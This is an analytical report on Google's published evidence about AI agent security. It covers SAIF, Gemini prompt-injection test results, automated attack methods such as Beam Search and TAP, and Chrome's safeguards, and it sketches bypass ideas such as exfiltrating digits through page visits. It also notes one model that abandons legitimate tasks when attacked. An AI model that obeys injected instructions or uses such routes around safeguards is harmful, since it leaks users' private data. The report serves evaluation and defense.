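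The whitepaper also contains no test results. It explains why an agent should ask before taking an irreversible action, but not how often any Google agent does. OpenAI's system card for Operator, despite its gaps, reports how often Operator does. Of the six questions for comparing these documents, the whitepaper fully answers only what can go wrong, and it does so for agents in general.

Some of this is reasonable in a short paper subtitled "An Introduction". The fuller whitepaper that Díaz and colleagues promised does not seem to have appeared by November 2026. Google publishes so much about agents, though, that it could have come out under another description. The SAIF page about agents then still referred readers to a single "detailed white paper on agent security", probably the one from May 2025.

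### SAIF's map of risks

Google has expanded SAIF into a set of web pages that help organizations find the risks relevant to them. The central page is a diagram that, according to Google's *SAIF Map*, divides the development of an AI system into four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. The lower half shows how a model is made, and the upper half shows how it is built into a product. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* is a guided tour of 15 risks, including data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), prompt injection and rogue actions.

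Google's *Risks* lists 15 risks, along with possible controls for each and the organizations that can put them in place. "Model creators" train or develop models, and "model consumers" use models to build products and applications. Google assigns four risks to creators alone, five to consumers alone and six to both. Data poisoning, for example, is the creators' responsibility because a company that only builds an app on a finished model can't clean the training data.

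Kotsovinos and Flynn listed three new elements when they announced SAIF 2.0: a risk map for agents, security capabilities for Google's own agents, and a donation of the risk map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework SAIF Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) dates the donation to 16 September, three weeks before the announcement.

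The agent map repeats much of the whitepaper. It traces an agent's work from the user's request through planning and tool use to the display of the answer. It lists the same two risks, and its three controls (user control, permissions and observability) correspond to the whitepaper's three principles. But SAIF is stricter about user control. Under SAIF, developers should ensure user approval for *any* action that changes the user's data or acts on the user's behalf, while the whitepaper requires approval only for critical or irreversible actions. The whitepaper's example policy would allow a $60 purchase without approval, but a developer who followed SAIF literally would have to make the agent ask the user first. A customer therefore can't tell from Google's guidance alone which purchases a Google agent will make without asking.

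SAIF also has a questionnaire for security practitioners, the *Agent Risk Self Assessment*. Its seven questions cover the agent's identity and credentials, its logs, human oversight, the safety of the underlying model, limits on tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection. The resulting report separates mitigations that are in place from those that "need consideration". Google doesn't collect the answers, and it disclaims liability for any loss from using the questionnaire.

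The questionnaire is a sensible way to start a conversation inside a company, but it can't measure security. One question is whether the agent has a mechanism for human oversight. A developer can answer yes whether the agent asks for confirmation in 99% of the necessary cases or 50%. For testing, the questionnaire offers no advice, because the space for the mitigation only repeats the question.

### Who can prevent a rogue action

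On the SAIF page about agents, Google lists model consumers as the only group that can mitigate rogue actions and as the group that can implement all three agent controls. It lists both model creators and consumers as able to mitigate sensitive data disclosure.

A travel company that builds a booking agent on Gemini is a "model consumer" in Google's sense, but someone who chats with Gemini is not. Google is also a model consumer when it puts an agent into its own browser or email service. Under its own framework, the main safeguards against rogue actions therefore belong to the product. Knowing how Google trained and tested Gemini would not tell a reader whether the agent in their inbox has to ask before it sends a message.

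This argument is limited because Google's labels show who *can* put a control in place, but don't require anyone to publish details of it. The responsibilities of creators and consumers also overlap. Google's *Risks* assigns prompt injection, a major cause of rogue actions, to both groups, and lists adversarial training as one of the controls. A creator who trains a model to ignore planted instructions will prevent some rogue actions in every product built on it. Tests of the model are therefore part of the evidence about a product, although they don't cover what SAIF assigns to consumers.

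CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) replaces Google's two groups with eight roles and tries to identify exactly one accountable party for each component. In one example, a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data from a database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card. The application developer is accountable for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The platform provider must contain the damage at the infrastructure level, and the organization running the chatbot must have classified its data and prepared for incidents.

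A company that fills several of these roles would take on the duties of each. CoSAI suggests minimum evidence for each type of vendor. Model providers should have evidence including model cards and red-team results, while agent providers should document how the agent behaves and how people can override it. A company that sells a finished AI service should have the evidence that applies to its whole system. If the agent acts with human approval, CoSAI asks for evidence that the approval process works and for quarterly override tests.

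The CoSAI framework is voluntary, and a vendor might show this evidence to business customers without publishing it. The framework isn't a Google document, although one of its reviewers gave a Google address. But it builds on the work that Google donated, and it supports the same conclusion about agents, that a model card covers only the model provider's share of the evidence.

### "Rolling out across Google agents"

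In the SAIF 2.0 announcement's one claim about Google's own products, Kotsovinos and Flynn write that security capabilities are "rolling out across Google agents" to make them secure by design and to apply the three principles. They don't name any agents or capabilities or give a schedule, so a customer couldn't tell from this claim whether a particular agent asked before sending mail.

Google had made similar claims before. Chuvakin wrote in June 2025 that Agentspace, a Google Cloud product, offered controls that follow the whitepaper's guidelines, such as authentication and logging. OASIS Open, the standards body that hosts CoSAI, published a statement about the donation, which says that SAIF contains the principles "we use to protect our own AI systems". These claims make it more plausible that Google follows its own advice, but they are too general to check.

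Later publications are more specific. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the browser's new defenses build on Google's agent security principles. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* names a Gemini component designed to require confirmation before high-impact actions. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promises user control and visible activity, under three principles of its own. In August, Google (2026) added user approval for sensitive steps to Workspace Studio, a tool for automating office work. In November, CodeMender, an agent that fixes security flaws in software, gained human checks on commands and local file changes, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026). Google had introduced CodeMender 13 months earlier, in the same post as SAIF 2.0.

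The October 2025 claim is therefore much easier to believe now. It is unclear whether these features are the "capabilities" Kotsovinos and Flynn meant, and which Google agents still lack them. Readers also have to collect the evidence from separate announcements about browsers, phones and office software.

### Willison's and Shostack's reviews

Two early reviewers liked much of the whitepaper but had different concerns. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, asks in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security* whether the defenses can work. He praises the policy engine for interrupting the user only when an action is risky, because people who are asked about everything soon click "yes" without reading. He also says the paper convinced him that there is a strong security argument for making an agent's actions visible.

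Willison's most pointed criticism is of the questions, such as whether an agent can "clearly distinguish" trusted input from untrusted input. He replies that no current agent can, so the wording "implies a solution that does not exist". He acknowledges that the paper admits the problem shortly afterward. The question is also defensible because an honest "no" should persuade a developer to restrict what the agent can do. But the paper is also meant for executives, and a busy executive might assume that a good team can answer "yes".

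Willison also doubts that an agent's permissions can safely change with the task. The only method he can think of is to have another AI adjust them, and an attacker might fool that AI too. A partial answer is to keep untrusted text away from the AI that makes the decision. Parker describes this approach in Chrome, where the component that decides which websites an agent may use never sees their unfiltered content. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes another such design, which checks each tool call against the user's intent and plain-language rules before the call runs. Both designs suggest that the idea is workable, but their adoption doesn't show how often they make the wrong decision.

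Willison disagrees most with defenses that depend on a model's judgment. He doubts that a system is worth adding if it can't give guarantees. He contrasts Google's approach with a stricter rule from a paper on design patterns for agents, under which untrusted input that an agent has read must be unable to trigger any consequential action. That rule would be safer, but it would rule out much of what people want from an email assistant, such as reading and answering a customer's message.

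An imperfect guard can still reduce the burden on other defenses. If a guard model catches 90 of the 100 malicious emails an agent receives, the user and the policy engine have to deal with only 10. But attackers adapt, so the guard may not keep catching 90%, which weakens this defense of the paper. Willison's case is therefore strongest for irreversible actions. Díaz and colleagues largely agree with him there, because they don't want to rely on a model's judgment alone for those actions either.

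In his review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, threat modeling specialist Adam Shostack focuses more on what readers can do with the paper. He thinks it can help buyers choose a provider and decide whether they need extra controls of their own. This seems too generous for buyers considering a particular Google agent, since the paper doesn't specify which controls that agent has, though it does give them a good list of questions to ask the salesperson.

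Shostack mocks the principle that agents' powers must have limitations as obvious ("Really? Thank you so much!"), but then defends stating it. He cites the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, where nobody seems to have laid down such a principle. The standard lacks strong authentication, so each developer has to invent it, and he expects many to do so badly.

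Shostack would like the paper to be clearer about who has to do what, especially in its passage on testing. He reads most of that passage as a list of jobs for Google's customers, though Díaz and colleagues appear to present it as part of Google's own approach. This ambiguity supports his criticism. SAIF's later agent page clears up part of the confusion by assigning the agent controls to model consumers. But Google says that all parties should do assurance, which includes testing, rather than assigning it to one of them, so responsibility for testing remains less clear than responsibility for the agent controls.

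Shostack also complains about the word "alignment", which Díaz and colleagues use to mean that an agent's actions match what the user intends. He asks whose interests count if the travel company Expedia uses Gemini to buy him a ticket. The paper's first principle gives every agent a controlling user, which is a partial answer. But the travel company writes the agent's standing instructions and could prefer the ticket with the higher commission. The whitepaper offers little help with conflicts between the business that sets up an agent and the customer who uses it.

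### Advice for developers in 2026

Google's newer guidance is more technical than the whitepaper and is mostly for people who build agents with Google's tools. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) provide code for a demonstration agent that handles refunds. In their scenario, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. They warn developers not to rely on an instruction such as "Never refund more than the order total", because an attacker can persuade a model to ignore it. They advise developers to assume that the model can be tricked and to put firm limits outside it.

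The demonstration limits its agent in three ways. The agent signs every change to the database with a cryptographic key, so an auditor can detect later tampering. Any program the agent writes runs in an isolated environment without network access. A gateway checks requests and database commands against fixed rules, much like the whitepaper's policy engine.

The sample code also shows how hard it is to write good rules. One rule catches only a fixed list of attack phrases. Another is supposed to stop excessive refunds by blocking any update to the orders that doesn't contain the text "149.00". A command to refund 10000.00 on every order priced at 149.00 contains that text, so the rule would let it through. The signature wouldn't help, because a hijacked agent would sign the fraudulent refund with its own valid key. This is teaching code and not a fair basis for judging Google's products, but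 it shows why a customer needs to know more about a product's safeguards than that they are "deterministic".

*Building secure multi-agent systems on Google Cloud*, by Kannan, Sizemore and Herriford, applies SAIF to a hypothetical system that handles warranty claims with three agents. The first reads the customer's complaint but has no access to the database. The second looks up the warranty with a database tool that accepts only a 12-character serial number, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. The third arranges shipping, but a person must click "Approve" before it creates a label. The example is much easier to follow than an abstract principle about limited powers, but its readers are potential Google Cloud customers, who would have to build and test the real system themselves.

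Google also sells these developers tools for supervising their agents. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026) describes one that scans the records of customers' agents for unusual sessions and has a language model examine the suspicious ones. The tool applies the principle of observable actions, although in September 2026 it was available only in private preview.

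In November 2026 Google set conditions for outside agents that connect to Workspace, its office software. According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), these agents must identify themselves as agents and connect through Google's MCP servers or its command-line tool. Both require users to confirm sensitive operations, such as sending email or changing who can see a file. Administrators can review what an agent did and cut off its access. Google plans to begin technical enforcement on 1 February 2027. The conditions reflect all three of the whitepaper's principles. Customers can learn from them when an outside agent must ask for confirmation, but not when Google's own agents must.

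## What Google measured in its report on attacks against Gemini

Google advises developers to put firm limits around the model because an attacker may fool it. For the Gemini injection report, Shi and colleagues built programs that write prompt injections and measured how often the injections fooled two generations of Gemini. Some success rates were close to 100%. The programs belong to a test suite that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of the model.

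### One text for every user

The attacker in these tests can put text into something that Gemini will retrieve, such as an email, but can't see the user's conversation or choose the wording of the user's request. Because the same text has to work on every user, the attacker's best plan is to find the one with the highest expected success:

$$x_{adv}^{*}=\arg\max_{x_{adv}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_{user},\,d_{priv}}\left[\mathcal{A}\left(M(x_{user},d_{priv},x_{adv}),\;d_{priv}\right)\right]$$

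The model $M$, the check $\mathcal{A}$ and their inputs are the same as in the ASR formula. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all requests and private data the attacker might encounter, and $\arg\max$ gives the text with the highest average.

Shi and colleagues estimate that average from simulated users, because nobody can compute it over every possible user. Their programs search for a good text but can't try every possible one, so a better text may exist.

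An attack counts as a failure if Gemini calls the tool as the attacker wants but gets one digit of the user's passport number wrong. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the attack also fails if Gemini just summarizes the malicious email.

A high score on this test is good evidence that an attack works, since the model has to do exactly what the attacker wants. But the test misses data theft that needs no tool call, such as the whitepaper's example of data hidden in an image's web address.

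### How the programs write injections

Writing injections by hand is slow because a person has to draft a text, submit it, read the response and try again. Google automated the process and makes the attacks as strong as it can, because weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is. Shi and colleagues used four methods, three of which the Gemini team describes in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

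- *Actor Critic* uses a second language model to suggest injections. The program submits each suggestion to Gemini and obtains a score, the probability that the attack would succeed. The second model uses the score to write a more persuasive version, and the cycle repeats.
- *Beam Search* starts with a blunt request to email the private data to the attacker. If that doesn't work, the program adds random tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) to the end. It keeps those that raise the probability of success and discards the rest. The finished injection may look like an ordinary sentence followed by gibberish.
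- *Tree of Attacks with Pruning* (TAP) has a language model write variations on an attack, develops the promising ones and drops the others. Other researchers invented it to make models produce forbidden material such as hate speech, and Google adapted it to steal data. It can use elaborate scenarios such as role-play.
- *Linear Generation* also produces injections automatically but, as its name suggests, in a single sequence instead of a branching tree.

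The Actor Critic and Beam Search attacks need probabilities from the target model, which an outsider may not be able to get. TAP needs only the model's written replies, so it is closer to what a stranger with an ordinary account could do. This makes TAP's results particularly important, and they include some of the highest success rates.

To test the finished injections, Google had Gemini write conversations between a user and an assistant that mention invented private details, such as passport numbers. The simulated agent had email or calendar tools. Each scenario had 500 test examples. Google kept these separate from the examples it used to develop the injections, so an injection couldn't score well just because it suited those development examples.

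With 500 examples, a measured rate of 50% has a small standard error, about 2.2 percentage points. But this covers only random variation in which conversations were included in the test. A second run of the search might find a much more effective injection, and 500 conversations generated by the same model may resemble each other more than 500 real inboxes do.

### Gemini 2.0 without added defenses

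In every setting that Shi and colleagues tried, at least one attack against Gemini 2.0 succeeded more than 70% of the time and cost less than $10 to produce. The attacker pays this cost only once and can then send the same text to any number of people.

Google's Gemini 2.5 report also compares Gemini 2.0 with the previous generation on an email test with passport numbers. The newer model resisted some attacks better: Actor Critic's success rate fell from 96.2% against Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68.0% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. But TAP's success rate rose from 82.2% to 98.4%.

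Google suggests that the newer model's greater capability helps the attacker here. TAP relies on creative scenarios, and a model that is better at following complicated scenarios may also be better at following malicious ones. In the same test, TAP succeeded 64.8% of the time against the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Google attributes this lower rate to Flash-Lite's weaker abilities, not to better security. A model can resist an attack because it recognizes the trick or because it can't carry out the attacker's instructions, and the ASR doesn't distinguish these.

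### Eight defenses and how they held up

Shi and colleagues next added eight defenses to the model, one at a time. Some change the prompt. In-context learning adds examples of attacks and correct responses, and a defense called Warning adds a caution. Spotlighting marks the retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Paraphrasing rewrites the retrieved text, which may break an attack that depends on exact wording.

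Other defenses check the model's input or output. A classifier looks for signs of an injection. In self-reflection, the model reviews its proposed response. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It could catch the gibberish in a Beam Search email, but it is much less likely to flag TAP's fluent English.

These defenses looked good against non-adaptive attacks, which Google had developed against the undefended model and reused. Google then repeated the search for attacks with each defense in place. The resulting adaptive attacks did better than the reused ones in 15 of 24 comparisons and tied in one. Google singles out spotlighting and self-reflection as defenses that became much less effective against adaptive attacks.

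In the remaining eight comparisons, the reused attack did better. An attacker who knows about a defense can always go back to the old text, so a perfect search would never do worse than the reused attack. The adaptive attacks probably did worse because the programs sometimes stopped at a mediocre injection. Adaptive testing is still much more informative than reusing old attacks, but when an adaptive attack fails, the cause may be a good defense or a poor search.

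### Gemini 2.5 after adversarial training

For Gemini 2.5, Google also trained the model itself on injections generated by its own automated attacks. Google DeepMind reports that this adversarial training made Gemini more resistant without significantly affecting its performance on normal tasks.

This table gives the success rates from the email test in Google's Gemini 2.5 report. Google published the rates for the newer models and the change from Gemini 1.5, so the 1.5 columns were calculated by adding or subtracting that change.

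| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all three attacks better than Gemini 2.0 Flash did, and Beam Search by a very large margin. Google credits the adversarial training, which is plausible. But a new generation of models differs from the last in many ways, so this table can't show how much of the improvement came from the training.

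Google also concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro is less resilient than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that Pro's greater capability still limits what the defenses can do. Beam Search had a 63.8% success rate against Pro, compared with 4.2% against Flash. But TAP, the attack that Google linked to greater capability in Gemini 2.0, succeeded less often against Pro than against Flash. Capability may explain part of the difference between the two models, but not the pattern across all three attacks.

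### Where the "47% reduction" comes from

Shi and colleagues summarize the improvement from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 as a 47% reduction in ASR. The figure is an average of six comparisons. If $a_i$ is the success rate before the change and $b_i$ the rate after it, the six falls add up to about 283 percentage points, and the average is

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(a_i-b_i)\approx\frac{283}{6}\approx 47.2\text{ percentage points}$$

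A reader could easily take "47% reduction" to mean that attacks succeeded 47% less often than before. That would be a relative fall, which divides each difference by its starting value:

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{a_i-b_i}{a_i}\approx 53.8\%$$

The email results from Google's Gemini 2.5 report show how the two calculations differ:

| Attack | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | Fall in points | Relative fall |
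|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 68.0% | 40.8% | 27.2 | 40.0% |
| Beam Search | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.0 | 93.8% |
| TAP | 98.4% | 53.6% | 44.8 | 45.5% |
| Mean | 77.9% | 32.9% | 45.0 | 59.8% |

Google's wording is loose, but it doesn't overstate the improvement, because the relative fall is the larger number. The averaging is a bigger problem, because Beam Search accounts for nearly half of the total fall in this table, and an attacker has no reason to use it when it almost always fails. They would use TAP, which still works more than half the time.

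This is even clearer in the calendar scenario, where TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.5 in 473 of 500 cases (94.6%). For a user, the highest success rate among the available attacks matters more than the average if attackers can find out which attack works best. Many attackers could do so, since each attack costs less than $10.

In another result that overstated the progress, the success rate of reused attacks fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that relying on this result would have misled them, because attacks adapted to the new model succeeded much more often.

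The most encouraging result came from adding the Warning defense to Gemini 2.5, which cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%, or from 473 successful thefts to 31. It's surprising that a written caution helped so much when training alone had done so little against this attack. Shi and colleagues doubt that the defense would generalize. The tests all involve a similar kind of theft, and the same caution might do little against an injection meant to do something else, such as change the time of a meeting.

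Still, the result supports Google's layered strategy, in which training is only one of several defenses. Google DeepMind accepts that no model is completely immune and says its goal is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### Why these figures don't give a product's risk

Shi and colleagues tested Flash models with single-turn attacks, in which the attacker's text has one chance to work. Most of the attacks used only text. The team ran them "directly on the model", without the safeguards in Google's released products. Google's Gemini 2.5 report adds results for a Pro model, but those attacks also targeted the model directly.

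A released product may be much safer than these figures suggest. By late 2026, for example, Google had classifiers that scan emails, files and web pages for injections before the Gemini agent's planner reads them. Fixed rules outside the model also restrict which web addresses the agent can open or send information to. Suppose a filter of this kind catches 90% of malicious emails, and users refuse 80% of the suspicious requests for confirmation that result from the rest. An injection that fools the model 94.6% of the time would then succeed in

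$$0.946\times 0.10\times 0.20\approx 1.9\%$$

of cases. The filter and refusal rates are invented, and a reader would need the real ones to estimate the risk. They would also need to know whether the safeguards fail on the same emails. If the injections that fool the model best are also the ones that the filter misses, multiplying the rates gives too low an answer.

A model's attack success rate also can't be converted into a product's by a fixed factor, because safeguards help more in some settings than in others. VentureBeat compared the injection results that four developers had published by mid-2026, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8. In a web browser, attacks on Anthropic's model succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In a coding environment, the rate fell from 7.03% to 2.09%. The safeguards reduced successful attacks by a factor of 63 in the browser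 and about 3.4 in the coding environment. A reader who saw only the rates without safeguards would have ranked the browser as the more dangerous place to use the model, although it was the safer one with safeguards on.

A product can also be more dangerous than the Gemini figures suggest. Real attackers can send several emails, spread an attack over a long conversation or hide instructions in an image. A product may give the agent tools that the tests left out. Shi and colleagues measured thefts through tool calls, so a low score is weak evidence that an agent would resist attacks meant to make it delete files or buy something. People may also find injections that Google's programs miss.

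The ASR therefore neither bounds nor estimates a product's risk. Google can use it to compare versions of a model under the same attacks and to test whether a defense survives an attacker who knows about it. It gives customers good evidence that a product shouldn't rely on Gemini alone to resist injections, but it doesn't show whether any Google product relies on Gemini alone.

### What Google has published since

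The published results for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 are now mainly of historical interest because Google has released several newer models. Shi and colleagues describe a test suite built for future versions too. If Google still runs it, the company should have comparable figures for the newer models.

Google doesn't seem to have published attack success rates for Gemini 3. VentureBeat found only a claim of increased resistance to prompt injection, with no success rate. Google discussed prompt injection under mitigations. Its separate report under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for risks of severe harm, described red teaming in several areas, but not prompt injection. Customers therefore had less evidence from Google about prompt injection for Gemini 3 than for Gemini 2.5, even though agents had become more common.

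The safety report for Google's latest flagship, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is much broader, covering safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, outside testing and the danger of losing control of the model. Its chapter on adversarial robustness deals with jailbreaks that could help someone carry out cyberattacks or cause chemical or biological harm. As with OpenAI's jailbreak claims for GPT-6 Astra, strong results against these jailbreaks wouldn't be evidence that the model resists indirect injection.

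### Outside tests of newer Gemini models

Researchers outside Google have partly filled the gap. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Three other groups built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and attacks that anyone can run on different models. *LivePI* (2026) varies where the agent encounters the malicious text, such as in an email or a shared code snippet. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) simulates agents working in different fields, including law. *INFUSE* (2026) measures whether an attack succeeds and whether the agent still completes the user's task.

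| Test | Gemini model | Attack success | Other models in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% |
| *LivePI* | 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | GLM-5: 27.8%; GPT-5.3-Codex: 27.2% |
| DTap, legal work | 3 Pro | 56.3% | GPT-5.2: 66.2%; GPT-5.4: 58.1%; Claude Opus 4.6: 9.5% |
| *INFUSE* | 2.5 Flash | 23.2% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 8.4% |
| *INFUSE* | 3 Flash Preview | 20.2% | GPT-4o-mini: 33.8% |
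| *INFUSE* | 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | Average of all models: 19.6% |

Gemini did poorly in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the competition, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest total in *LivePI*, though only slightly higher than the next two models. In DTap's legal tasks, Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than two GPT models but far worse than Claude Opus 4.6. Its attack success rate in another DTap field was 60.0%.

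The competition's 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is far below the 63.8% that Google reported for the same model. Most of the difference probably comes from what each test counts. Google searched for the best injection it could find and reported the percentage of simulated users it worked on. The competition counted every attempt, including the many bad ones that people submit while they learn what works. Of more than 271,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. An attack also had to hide what it was doing to count as a success. On the other hand, participants could see the whole conversation, which Google's attacker can't.

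In the competition, attacks that beat the most robust models worked on 44% to 81% of attempts when the researchers tried them on other models, but attacks that beat weak models seldom worked on stronger ones. This fits the misleading fall from 92% to 18% in Google's tests with reused attacks, because old attacks on a weak model are a poor way to judge a better one.

The researchers also found that a model's family and training mattered more to its robustness than its capability did. Google's view that greater capability makes Gemini harder to defend can still be true, since Google compared models within a single family and the competition compared models from different developers. But the competition suggests that a capable model doesn't have to be weak against attacks, because Claude Opus 4.5 was highly capable and had the lowest attack success rate of all.

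It's harder to say whether Gemini has improved since version 2.5. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash Preview 20.2% of the time, compared with 23.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model's result comes from only 94 runs, with a standard error of about four points, so the difference could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview did much worse, at 41.9%, but it belongs to a cheaper line of models, so comparing it with a Flash model would mix up the effects of age and size.

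The measured success rate also depends on the scoring method. *INFUSE* scored each run with both a language model and a simpler automatic check. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model counted 23.2% of attacks as successful and the simpler check counted 18.5%. That difference is larger than the apparent improvement between the two generations.

A low attack success rate also doesn't always mean that the user is well served. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lower rates in *INFUSE*, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the researchers added attacks. An email agent that abandons its work whenever it encounters a suspicious message protects the user's data but leaves their mail unsorted. A model can also resist attacks because it is less capable. In DTap's legal tasks, an open model called OSS-120B had a lower attack success rate than the GPT models partly because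 it couldn't keep track of enough text and missed the injected instructions. Google had offered a similar explanation for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

The results also depend on where the attacker puts the text. In *LivePI*, malicious emails succeeded between 2.0% and 20.0% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks through Gist, a code-sharing service, succeeded 20.0% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and never against the other four models. For a customer whose agent reads only email, the email result is more relevant than Gemini's overall rate of 29.6%.

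DTap comes closest to testing whole agents, because it runs each model inside software for building or operating agents. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 9.5% of the time in Anthropic's own coding software and 12.5% of the time in OpenClaw, another agent program. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 56.3% of the time in Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools that Google offers to outside developers. That result should concern a law firm that plans to build an agent with the kit and add few safeguards of its own. It's much weaker evidence about the agents in Chrome or the Gemini app, where Google chooses the tools and adds its own checks.

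## What Google publishes about individual agent products

Google has described many of the checks around its own agents, mostly in blog posts about Chrome, Workspace and Gemini. These posts are much more specific than the whitepaper and cover what happens between an agent's decision to click a button and the click itself. But the Chrome and Workspace posts don't include how often attacks get past the safeguards, even though Google measures this.

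### How Chrome vets an agent's next action

Parker explained the security design of Chrome's agent in December 2025, when Google had released only a preview of it. The agent works in the user's own browser, where they may be logged in to their bank and email. An attacker who hijacked an unrestricted agent could have it copy a private message from one site and paste it into another.

Google's illustration of the design shows an agent shopping for T-shirts. Suppose a fake customer review on the shop's page tells the agent to open the user's email and copy the newest message into the review form. The attack would have to get past these checks:

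1. *Chrome limits what the model can read.* Web pages often contain frames from other sites, such as advertisements. If a frame comes from a site that is irrelevant to the task, Chrome doesn't show it to the model. The fake review is part of the shop's own page, so the model sees it.
2. *A classifier scans the page for injections.* It runs while the planner, the Gemini model that chooses the next step, is working. If it recognizes the review as an attack, Chrome blocks actions based on it.
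3. *Chrome checks new sites.* If the review fools the planner, it proposes opening the user's email. Another model first decides whether that site is relevant to buying a T-shirt.
4. *The User Alignment Critic checks the action.* This separate model sees information about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. It approves the action if it serves the user's goal and vetoes it otherwise. After a veto, the planner tries a different plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.
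5. *The user may have to approve the action.* Posting someone's email in a public review could count as a consequential action, in which case the agent should stop and ask.

The critic never reads the review, so the attacker can't try to manipulate it directly, which is an obvious strength even without a test score. The attacker may still influence it indirectly, because the planner has read the review and proposes the action that the critic evaluates.

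The design also suggests that the critic will miss attacks whose resulting actions still appear to match the user's request. If the review leads the planner to choose the attacker's overpriced shirt, adding it to the cart still looks like what the user wanted, because the critic doesn't have access to the page and can't compare prices.

The limits on websites are easier to put into numbers. Let $R$ be the set of sites the agent may read and $W$ the set of those where it may also click and type. A hijacked agent can carry data from one site to another only if it can read the first and write to the second, so the number of possible routes is

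$$|W|\times(|R|-1)$$

If a user is logged in to 30 sites, an agent without limits could carry data from any one of them to any other, which gives $30\times 29=870$ routes. If the agent is limited to what its task requires, and the task requires reading three sites and writing to only one of them, there are two routes. A reader can calculate both numbers from the design alone.

However, the calculation assumes that Chrome approves the right sites, and a model makes at least some of those decisions. Parker also says that the first version is simpler and tracks only the sites where the agent can both read and write. If this means that every approved site is writable, the three sites in the example allow six routes instead of two.

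Chrome applies a fixed rule to web addresses that the model writes itself, since these could carry stolen data. The agent can open such an address only if it is already known and public, and an address containing someone's passport number shouldn't be. An attacker could still get the number by preparing ten public pages, one for each digit, and having the agent visit them in the order the digits appear. But Chrome would also have to accept the attacker's site as relevant to the task.

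Parker words some confirmations more cautiously than others. Chrome requires confirmation before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. But before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause". OpenAI published how often ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation when it should have, but Parker gives no equivalent figure for Chrome.

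Google tests the whole set of defenses. Its automated system builds malicious websites in an isolated environment, starting from attacks that security researchers wrote and using language models to create more. It prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements and social media posts, and attacks that could cause lasting harm. Engineers use the attack success rate to check whether a change has made Chrome safer. Parker doesn't publish the rate. He says Google pays outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.

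Parker therefore covers the product, its risks and its safeguards well, but he doesn't explain why Google considered the remaining risk low enough for a release. His account may also not match the configuration a particular employee uses. Google Cloud has since described "auto browse", a task automation feature, for businesses. Employers set access rules for staff who sign in to Chrome, so they control part of the configuration.

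### Safeguards in Workspace and Gemini

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) covers Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app. It describes five safeguards in addition to the training of Gemini 2.5. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out. Extra instructions around the retrieved text tell the model to stick to the user's request. Gemini also removes suspicious links and doesn't display images from outside addresses. It asks for confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, and notifies users when it has stopped an attack.

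The rule about images is the easiest to evaluate. If Gemini never loads outside images, the whitepaper's example of stealing data through an image's URL fails no matter how the attacker words the email. The rule about links is weaker because Google must recognize a link as suspicious, and an attacker can set up a new website. Chrome's rule for URLs that the model writes is stricter because it accepts only known URLs.

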